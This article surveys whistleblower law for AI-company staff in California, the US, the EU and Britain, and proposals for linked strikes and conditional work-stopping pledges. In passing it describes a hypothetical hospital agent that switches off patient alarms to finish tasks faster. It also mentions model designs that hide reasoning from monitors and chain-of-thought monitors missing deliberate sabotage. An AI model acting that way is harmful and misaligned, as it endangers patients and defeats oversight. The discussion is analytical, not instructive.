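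To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping control. A model that might harm thousands of people one at a time could fall outside the definition, and so could a cyberattack of any size that a person directs.

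A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and inform the board every quarter. The list of recipients does not include evaluators, journalists or NGOs.

Someone who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask for a court order. She has to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This shift in the burden of proof may deter a company more than the civil penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

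SB 53 might protect the three OpenAI researchers more for what they told their managers than for what they told METR. They probably count as covered employees if they worked under Californian contracts. Balesni says he took his proposal to a senior executive. A court would have to decide whether a warning about designs that are harder to monitor described a "specific and substantial danger" or only a general worry. If the warning did describe such a danger and contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence of misconduct.

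### Other American rules

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal laws protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud or unsafe workplaces. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, employees of listed companies may report suspected fraud against investors to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If they are fired for it, they can win back their job and lost pay. Anthropic's staff have had this protection at least since the company listed in November. A safety warning could qualify if their employer had misled investors about the danger.

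A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the commission. The rule covers unlisted companies such as OpenAI, and the whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on it. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to evaluators or campaign groups, or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

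New York protects whistleblowers more broadly than most states. Employees and many individual contractors may report conduct that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is lawful. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body. A court can order an employer that retaliates to reinstate them and pay damages. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that the state's attorney general has opened for AI workers. From 1 January 2027, she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, the state's 2025 law on large AI developers.

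### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill many of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect present and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Reports in the last category could concern lawful conduct, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

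The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration.

The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. He and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

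Congress could also remove some protection. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If those rules also replaced the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, staff in the state would depend on whatever protection Congress enacted instead.

Like SB 53, the bill omits evaluators and the press from its list of recipients, so it would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR. One reason to prefer a public authority is that it owes duties of confidentiality and can act on what it learns. But no American authority has a clear mandate over frontier AI, so a report may reach an office that cannot investigate it.

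### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum rules that each member state puts into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The people it protects include employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, job applicants and suppliers' workers, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation.

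The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields. Breaches include lawful acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A researcher who believes that her employer has hidden such a risk can therefore report a breach, but one who thinks a well-documented model is still too dangerous may have no breach to report.

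A whistleblower may use an internal channel or go straight to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous messages. She may go public only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act within the time limit or the danger is imminent. Member states must provide compensation and interim relief, and an employer that punishes her must prove it acted for another reason.

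Some national laws protect workers more broadly. Irish law, which covers the European headquarters of several American technology companies, also protects workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The Act covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. A worker may disclose information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal and may be in another country.

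How easily a worker gains protection depends on whom she tells. She needs only a reasonable belief if she tells her employer, and she can tell her lawyer anything relevant when seeking legal advice. She can also go to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit and she believes the information is substantially true. The list includes the data protection and workplace safety regulators, but it appears to include no body responsible for the safety of frontier AI as a whole.

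If she tells anyone else, including an NGO or a journalist, she has to pass a stricter test. She must believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. In most cases she must already have told her employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Telling that person must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. If the danger is exceptionally serious, she need not have gone to anyone else first.

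An employer that dismisses an employee for a protected disclosure owes her unlimited compensation, however briefly she has worked there. If she applies within seven days, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act, and this exception matters for military work.

### From London to California

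Suppose an engineer works in London for the British subsidiary of a Californian AI company. She discovers in tests that the company's agent, which hospitals in Britain and the EU use to manage their computers, sometimes switches off patient alarms to finish a task faster. Her manager refuses to delay an update that will make this more common. She sends the test results to an evaluator in California.

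British law gives her the best chance of keeping her job or winning compensation. The results are information about a danger to health, and it doesn't matter that some of the patients are in France. Since she has already told her manager, she meets one of the main conditions for telling an outsider. A tribunal would still ask whether it was reasonable to send the results to this evaluator, and whether she sent more than the evaluator needed. It would probably view sending them to an expert group bound by confidentiality more favourably than posting them on social media.

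Disappearing messages would help protect her from discovery, but if she ended up in court, she might struggle to prove what she had disclosed.

She could not rely on SB 53, even though the company and the evaluator are both in California, because the law governs only Californian employment contracts. She could tell the EU's AI Office, which might be able to make the company fix the problem. But if the company then dismissed her, she would have to go to a British tribunal, which does not apply the directive. The AI Office is not on Britain's official list either, so the tribunal would apply the same stricter test to her message to the AI Office as to her message to the evaluator.

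Her colleagues elsewhere would face different rules. The table assumes that each law covers the danger itself.

| Recipient | Employee in London (British law) | Colleague in San Francisco (SB 53) | Colleague in the EU (minimum under the directive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Public authority | Protected if on the official list, otherwise under the stricter test | Protected if the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if responsible for the matter |
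| Evaluator, without company approval | Protected only under the stricter test | Not protected | Not protected |
| Journalist | Protected only under the stricter test, which is harder to pass | Not protected | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger |

Unless the company had broken a law, the colleague in San Francisco would be protected only if she also believed that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Failures that harmed one patient at a time might never meet that condition.

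The evaluator's own staff have little protection against retaliation. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers none. An AI company cannot dismiss these staff, but it can end their access, which may deter them almost as much as dismissal would.

A company could solve much of the London engineer's problem by authorising staff to raise concerns with the evaluator. British law treats a disclosure made under a procedure the employer has authorised as a disclosure to the employer. EU law also allows an outside party to run a company's internal reporting channel. OpenAI's researchers wanted something close to this when they asked for clear rules on outside contacts.

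None of these laws gives much protection to staff who raise concerns about military contracts like those that led DeepMind's staff to organise. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A British engineer could argue that a targeting system endangers civilians, but the details are likely to be classified, and disclosing them may be a crime.

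### Groups that help

Several nonprofits help people decide what to do before they disclose anything. Psst, founded in 2024 for people in technology and government, runs an encrypted "safe" where workers can deposit information and either ask for legal help at once or wait to see whether someone else deposits something similar. If two people independently describe the same problem, their accounts are harder to dismiss, and lawyers can present the information without either person being the only possible source.

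The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders ask independent experts questions without naming their employer or revealing secrets. An engineer can check whether a test result is alarming before risking her career. In Britain, the charity Protect gives workers free legal advice on whistleblowing. Larger groups also lobby for better laws, and 22 organisations signed a letter supporting Grassley's bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

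These services depend on keeping the worker's identity secret. If her name becomes known, the company can look for other faults in her record, and future employers may avoid her. Secrecy also lets a lawyer check the information before it harms a company that has done nothing wrong. But an anonymous claim persuades fewer people, and investigators cannot easily ask the source to explain it.

A worker who copies documents in secret may still be found out, because the company can check its own file records and may ask to examine staff phones, as OpenAI did. Handing documents to an NGO does not automatically count as taking legal advice. A worker is usually safer describing her problem to a lawyer before she copies anything.

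### Disclosure and collective action

Whistleblower laws protect people who pass certain kinds of information to certain recipients. They do not protect a refusal to work, and they rarely protect petitions, which mostly contain opinions. If 500 engineers signed a letter calling a model unsafe, any protection for signing it would more likely come from labour law, such as the American rules on concerted activity. Whistleblower law might protect one engineer who gave the test results to a regulator, even if all her colleagues disagreed with her.

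An employee can disclose information without the support of most colleagues, and the disclosure can help win that support. Staff at a large company know little about other teams' work, and many will not sign a letter about a danger they have only heard rumours of. At Microsoft, leaked documents achieved what more than a year of petitions had not. Disclosure can also divide a workforce, since colleagues may resent someone who exposes their project or brings investigators into the office.

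Disclosures authorised by a company can also prompt staff to act. Korbak helped make METR's report on the Hugging Face attack possible as part of his job, and Jacob Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the report had shocked him days before he resigned. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, staff at OpenAI and its rivals will have less evidence to act on together.

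## Proposals for linked strikes and pledges at rival AI companies

An employee who is afraid to object alone might speak up if enough people at her company and its rivals promised to join her. Two proposals from 2026 would organise such promises. One is a conditional pledge, in which researchers would stop improving models once enough people at every frontier AI company had signed. The other is a plan for linked strikes, in which staff groups at rival companies would each agree to strike if their own employer took a step that both groups considered dangerous. By early December, neither proposal appeared to have led to a stoppage.

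The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports organising of this kind. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, it began as an experimental project to help staff "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. The coalition helps interested employees and is looking into several forms of organisation, which need not be unions.

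By then, some AI staff were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. People usually sacrifice little by signing a letter, so executives learn little from it about what their staff would give up. They would learn more from a promise to stop work.

### How the conditional pledge would work

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in 2026, proposes a pledge in which each researcher promises to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The pledge takes effect only if at least N employees of every frontier company sign. Organisers would choose K and N after surveying staff about what they would accept and what was holding them back. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, because staff could lose their jobs if their answers leaked. The organisers would therefore need a university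 or research institute as a partner.

The idea comes partly from biology, where researchers recently agreed to halt work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells) because they could not rule out a catastrophe. They stopped before anyone had made such an organism or built a business on it, whereas AI researchers would be stopping work that already earns their employers billions of dollars.

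Signatories could keep the pledge by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, by walking out, or by coming to work and doing only safety research. The company would lose about as much work in each case, but the legal risk to staff varies. A manager can refuse a request for leave, and in the United States doing only safety research would generally be an unprotected partial strike.

The proposal provisionally lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N is 50, and 500 people sign at Anthropic but only 49 at DeepSeek, nobody stops. This rule assures signatories that every rival will lose some staff too, but it also lets the least willing workforce block all the others.

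Fifty people might not slow OpenAI much either. It had roughly 10,000 staff on LinkedIn in July, so the effect would depend on whether the 50 included the researchers who carry out its largest training runs. A threshold based on a share of those researchers would make more sense, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it had been met because companies do not publish who does what.

### What one researcher stands to gain

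Suppose a joint halt is worth 10 to each researcher, because it makes her own future safer, and she loses 4 in pay and career prospects if she stops work. If the halt happens, she gets the 10 whether or not she stops work. If there is no halt and she keeps working, she gets 0.

| Signatures from other people | She signs | She does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too few, even if she adds hers | 0 | 0 |
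| Exactly one more needed | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| Enough without her | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |

A researcher who stopped work alone, without a pledge, would have a payoff of −4. The pledge removes that risk because it binds her only if enough others sign. If exactly one more signature is needed, signing is worth 6 to her. But if enough people have already signed, she does better by letting them stop work without her.

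She has to decide without knowing how many others will sign. Let p be the chance that exactly one more signature is needed and q the chance that enough others will sign without her. On average, signing gains her 6p and loses her 4q, so it benefits her only if p is more than two-thirds of q. In a large workforce p is usually small. If p is 2% and q is 10%, she can expect to gain 0.12 and lose 0.40, so a selfish researcher would not sign.

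A less selfish researcher might sign. If she counts the benefit to 1,000 researchers, including herself, providing the deciding signature is worth 10,000 minus the 4 she gives up. A 2% chance of that is worth about 200, far more than the 0.40 she might lose. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have a good reason to sign. The pledge would have more trouble attracting people who merely prefer a slower pace.

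Organisers could set the threshold close to the number of people they expect to sign, which would make each signature more likely to be decisive. But a few unexpected refusals would then make the pledge fail. Signatories might also break their promises, because once a halt has begun, one who goes back to work is better off by 4 as long as enough others stay out. A court is unlikely to enforce her pledge, so the organisers would have to rely on her conscience and her reputation among colleagues.

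### Secrecy, verification and withdrawal

Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked. A secure website would keep the names confidential until the pledge took effect, then publish them. Until then it would show running totals under labels such as "Org. A", so that signatories could see a halt approaching and make plans. With only seven companies on the list, people who knew the size of each workforce could probably guess which label was which. And if one company's total stayed at zero, employees elsewhere would conclude that signing was pointless.

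Verifying where someone works is even harder. A website can email a code to her work address, but the message passes through the employer's servers, where the employer could see it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concedes that this method probably cannot be made risk-free. A lawyer could check payslips instead, but would then know the workers' names, which both employers and hackers would want.

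Cryptography could protect the stored list. With a method called secret sharing, the organisers encrypt the names and give each signatory a piece of the key. They can require any 50 pieces to unlock the list, so that 49 reveal nothing and even the organisers cannot read it early. But the method cannot distinguish an honest signatory from a manager who signs to expose the others. If managers supplied the last few signatures, the website would publish the genuine names and fewer people would stop work than had signed.

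If too few people sign for a halt to go ahead, those who did sign are also safe only while their names stay secret. After a leak, a researcher could lose a promotion or her job over a halt that never happened.

The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would require them to withdraw if they left the company. Few people with a visa application or a new baby would sign without the right to withdraw. But some people might sign while a halt looked remote and withdraw as it came closer. To address this, organisers could wait a week after the total passed N and then ask everyone to confirm. They would lose some signatories, but the rest would be more likely to keep their pledge.

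The proposal's author thinks that even a pledge that never took effect might be useful, because a public count of researchers prepared to risk their jobs would impress officials more than another petition. The author also thinks that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to restrain the industry themselves. The second argument seems less convincing, because officials could just as easily conclude that the researchers were not very worried. A pledge that stalled at a dozen names might also make July's letter, which had 1,300 signatures, look less serious.

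### Scott Alexander's linked strikes

The blogger Scott Alexander published his proposal in autumn 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. He suggests that staff at each company form an organisation, which would not need official recognition and could call itself a research council.

His example concerns the designs two of those researchers had warned about, which let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Suppose OpenAI's managers order staff to build such a model because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's staff group asks Anthropic's group whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If the answer is yes, the managers lose their reason to hurry, and staff at both companies can refuse with less fear of helping a rival.

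Alexander thinks that even staff who trust their managers should organise, because executives who want to slow down may be unable to agree to do so without breaking antitrust law. A staff group could also hold a company to its promises, for example by demanding that outside evaluators start work by a fixed date. Brookings had similarly suggested in 2025 that AI researchers could organise to influence how companies evaluate models and which research gets resources.

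He argues that these researchers need labour law less than most workers do. A coffee chain can replace its baristas, but an AI company will want to negotiate with a dozen top researchers whatever the law allows. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI supports this view. But Google dismissed about 50 protesters in 2024, and OpenAI was willing to lose three safety specialists in a week, although KJZZ reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. A company most needs to keep the people who make its models more capable, while the most worried staff often work on safety, so many of them would need the law's protection.

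### What American law counts as concerted activity

Alexander is right that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 can protect two people acting together, even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore.

But he exaggerates when he suggests that almost anything resembling labour activism qualifies, because the employees must be pursuing their interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) refused to protect two nursing-home workers who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had complained on behalf of the patients. A researcher who says that a model endangers the public is in a similar position.

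Staff who publicly criticise their employer's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute, but the leaflets did not mention it. AI staff who call their employer's model dangerous would be safer if they explained how the danger affected their own work.

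Some demands are plainly about working conditions, such as a rule against dismissal without good cause or a request for enough people on a safety team to do the work. Alexander's best example is the automation of AI research, which threatens the researchers' own jobs. A ban on one model design has a much weaker connection to working conditions. Alexander accepts that staff probably could not argue that human extinction would worsen their working conditions, since it would be just as bad for everybody else.

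Under the US Code (2011), employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. Courts require objective evidence of a danger in the workplace itself, such as gas in a mine, so fear of what a model might do to the world in three years would not meet that test.

The definition of a strike in the US Code (2013) includes a "concerted slowdown", but that does not make a research strike protected.

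### Supervisors and bargaining

Some of the researchers with the most leverage have no protection because the Act excludes supervisors. The NLRB's text of the *National Labor Relations Act* defines a supervisor as someone who has authority to hire, promote, assign or discipline other employees, among other powers, and who uses independent judgement in doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act*, a job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor. A "team lead" who only schedules experiments may be an ordinary employee, while one who decides on bonuses is probably a supervisor.

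In 1974 the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who help set the employer's policies. A senior scientist who chooses a company's research direction might fall into this category even if nobody reports to her. The company could then lawfully dismiss her for joining a strike unless her contract said otherwise.

A union with majority support can compel an employer to bargain, but only over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, although it did have to discuss the effects on staff. By the same reasoning, a union at OpenAI could probably insist on talks about layoffs caused by automated research, but not about whether to build a particular model.

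A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* worried that staff would get no legally protected union if only 49% voted for one. They would have no right to bargain, but the 49% could still take joint action under the Act, which is why Alexander prefers informal groups. A majority would be hard to win anyway. According to Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, only 1.3% of workers in American professional and technical services are unionised. She also cites research suggesting that people who chose the industry because they believed in its benefits may organise when their employer betrays that belief.

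The Act forbids an employer, even a sympathetic one, to dominate or finance a labour organisation. The definition covers any staff committee that deals with the employer over working conditions, whatever its name. If Anthropic set up and paid for a research council that negotiated over workloads, the company could be breaking the law.

### How a company can replace strikers

A company cannot dismiss protected strikers for striking, but since a 1938 Supreme Court ruling it has been able to permanently replace those who strike over economic demands. Replaced strikers who offer to return remain entitled to suitable vacancies, so Alexander is wrong to describe them as fired once their jobs are full. A vacancy might appear within weeks at a fast-growing company, but might never appear at one that was automating its research.

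People who strike against an unfair labour practice, such as illegal retaliation, have a stronger right to return to their jobs. The employer must take them back even if it has to dismiss their replacements. In September 2026 about 14,000 security officers authorised such a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies but work for contractors such as Allied Universal, so their legal dispute is with the contractors.

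AI researchers could use the same rule if their employer illegally punished a colleague for organising. They would be much better protected if they struck over that punishment than over a model's design. An AI company that wanted to avoid a strike would therefore be unwise to retaliate against the first few organisers.

### When a strike becomes a secondary boycott

The American ban on secondary boycotts protects companies that are neutral in a dispute. In the 1982 case about the dockers who refused Soviet cargo, the neutral company was Allied International, an American importer of Russian wood products. Justice Powell, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that the right to free speech did not protect this kind of coercion. Townsend reported in *US dockers liable in Soviet boycott* that the union faced heavy damages.

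In another case from the same boycott, the Court held that the stoppage was still a labour dispute despite its political motive, so a federal judge could not order the dockers back to work at an employer's request. The NLRB can still get such an order. It must give complaints about secondary boycotts priority and go to court if it finds reasonable grounds for them. Alexander says he would welcome borderline cases because the courts might take longer than AI does and any penalty would probably be weak, but he is probably wrong on both points when the case involves a secondary boycott.

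His own example looks fairly safe from this ban. Anthropic's staff would be striking against Anthropic over its own decision, and OpenAI's staff against OpenAI, so neither company would be a neutral. The risk would increase if Anthropic's staff stopped work because of something OpenAI had done. Even then, the ban requires that the strikers meant to disrupt someone's business relationships, and lawyers could dispute that because the two companies are rivals and don't supply each other.

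Calling the group a research council would not avoid the ban, which applies to any labour organisation, recognised or not. A group that discussed only public safety might not count as a labour organisation, but its members would then find it harder to claim to be protecting their interests as employees. Colleagues abroad would have to follow their own countries' strike laws.

### Why unions have more freedom under antitrust law

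Workers have an exemption from antitrust law because otherwise any strike could count as an illegal agreement to withhold labour. Congress declared in 1914 that human labour is "not a commodity". The Supreme Court held in 1941 that a union keeps the exemption as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Alexander is therefore right that staff groups can coordinate more freely than their employers.

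An electricians' union in New York lost the exemption in 1945 because it had joined local manufacturers and contractors to keep equipment made elsewhere out of the city. This let the manufacturers charge more and gave the union's members more work. In 1965 the Court added that a union may not agree with one group of employers on the wages it will impose on their competitors. That case involved claims that the mineworkers' union and large coal companies had tried to drive smaller mines out of business.

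Linked strikes could also run into antitrust law. If Sam Altman privately encouraged OpenAI's staff group to arrange a strike threat at Anthropic, a court might treat this as an agreement between the two companies, made through their employees. Alexander concedes that a "nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Dario Amodei could be illegal. Staff would be safer if they decided for themselves and kept executives out of the talks. A conditional pledge should probably exclude executives too. Amodei could sign July's letter more safely because it was a petition to the government, which antitrust law generally allows.

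Judges applying the 1941 test would readily accept that a union fighting layoffs is acting in its own interest, but they might not accept that a union striking to protect the whole world is doing so.

Professional bodies have less protection from antitrust law because they do not represent employees in a dispute with an employer, and their members often include consultants and business owners. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price for contracts. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that a society could not restrict it on the ground that it was dangerous. An AI professional society that organised a slowdown because it considered the race between companies unsafe would be making much the same argument.

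In the 1990 case, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., had refused to take new cases defending poor people until the city raised their fees. The city agreed within about two weeks. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, however badly the city had paid them. The exemption for labour did not cover the lawyers because they were in business for themselves.

Both rulings concerned prices, and courts might be more lenient toward a boycott that earned its members no money. The Association for Computing Machinery could certainly publish a standard for monitoring models and lobby for it. It would take a bigger legal risk if it told members to refuse work from any company that ignored the standard.

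### Unvested shares and visas

AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares that they earn over several years. Someone with $4 million of shares, earned evenly over four years, forfeits $3 million if she loses her job after one year. She might accept that loss to prevent a disaster, but probably not to protest one worrying test result. Anthropic's stock market listing may make its staff bolder, since they will be able to sell the shares they have earned once any restrictions end. But the listing also gives them a reason to want the share price to stay high.

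Visas are a more urgent problem for some researchers. The conditional pledge proposal cites a finding that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents. Immigration rules do not treat taking part in a strike as a breach of the H-1B, a common work visa, but a researcher on one who is dismissed has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or make other arrangements.

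A nonprofit could offer to sponsor people who lost their jobs this way. It would have to give them real work, and few nonprofits could suddenly employ dozens of highly paid researchers. Another AI company could do so more easily, unless the strike had made its managers nervous about hiring them.

The American labour lawyer Matt Bruenig thinks such objections are too pessimistic. One sceptic argued that a union would not work because of the limits on bargaining, the exclusion of supervisors, visas and unvested shares. Bruenig disagreed with much of this argument and persuaded the sceptic that a union was possible. Other supporters point out that unions already negotiate over many of these problems. A contract can forbid dismissal without good cause, provide help with immigration, and let shares keep vesting during a strike.

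Those terms would be valuable, but an AI company would have to agree to them first, and new American unions usually take more than a year to negotiate a first contract. The first people to strike would have no contract and at most a strike fund to support them. Paying 200 researchers $20,000 a month for three months would cost $12 million, which their wealthier colleagues could probably raise, but the fund could not replace the millions of dollars in shares that each striker would lose.

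### Chinese staff and companies outside the pact

Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek would risk much more than their shares. All legal unions in China belong to a federation led by the Communist Party, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. Officials could treat a secret foreign website as a threat to national security if it asked engineers to stop work on a strategic technology. Organisers should not invite Chinese staff to sign unless they can protect them, which they probably cannot do at present.

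The pledge will almost certainly never take effect if Chinese companies stay on the list, but removing them means American researchers have to accept that some competitors will keep working. The proposal leaves open which option to choose and whether a version without Chinese staff would still be worthwhile. It might be, since a halt would also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models.

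American companies outside a pact would be a more immediate problem. One commenter on the pledge compared companies using an index of model capability. The best model that spring scored 160, Meta's best scored 155, and the leading scores were rising by 13.6 points a year, which put Meta about four and a half months behind. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stopped for a year, Meta could overtake them well before they returned. A one-month halt would be much less risky but would leave little time for safety research or new laws.

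The discussion of *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* includes the same objection to unions. If organised staff slow their own companies, a company without a union becomes more likely to build the most powerful AI first. Alexander accepts that Meta or DeepSeek could go ahead with a design that two other companies had given up. He hopes the pact would give the rest of the industry a standard to adopt, or governments a starting point for regulation. This is possible, but a US government whose president had called the alarm about AI a "hoax" would be unlikely to use it that way soon.

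### Agreeing on the trigger

A conditional pledge takes effect when enough people sign, so nobody has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, but the halt may begin when nothing unusual is happening. Linked strikes would begin at a more useful moment, but the two groups would first have to define the dangerous step.

A ban on models that hide their reasoning would be hard to apply, because every current model does some processing that it does not write down. If the groups banned a specific design instead, managers could order a slightly different one. If the groups waited for a serious accident before acting, they might be too late. Staff could choose a measurement, such as how often a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses deliberate sabotage in a test. But a company could improve its score on that test without making the model easier to monitor in practice.

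Each group would also need to know what the other company was building. An Anthropic researcher who described a new model to a friend at OpenAI would give away trade secrets, and Anthropic could dismiss her for it. An independent evaluator could examine both companies and tell the two groups only whether either had crossed the line. The companies would have to give the evaluator more access than they do now, since Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model designs. The companies could withdraw that access when a strike looked likely.

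Staff also want different things. Some joined these companies to build powerful AI quickly, and a group that decided by majority vote could end up asking for faster progress. Alexander suggests organizing first around job losses from automated research, which could attract people who have no strong views on safety. But managers could then offer generous severance pay to everyone whose job AI took over. Those who had joined the group to protect their livelihoods might accept, leaving too few people to strike over safety.
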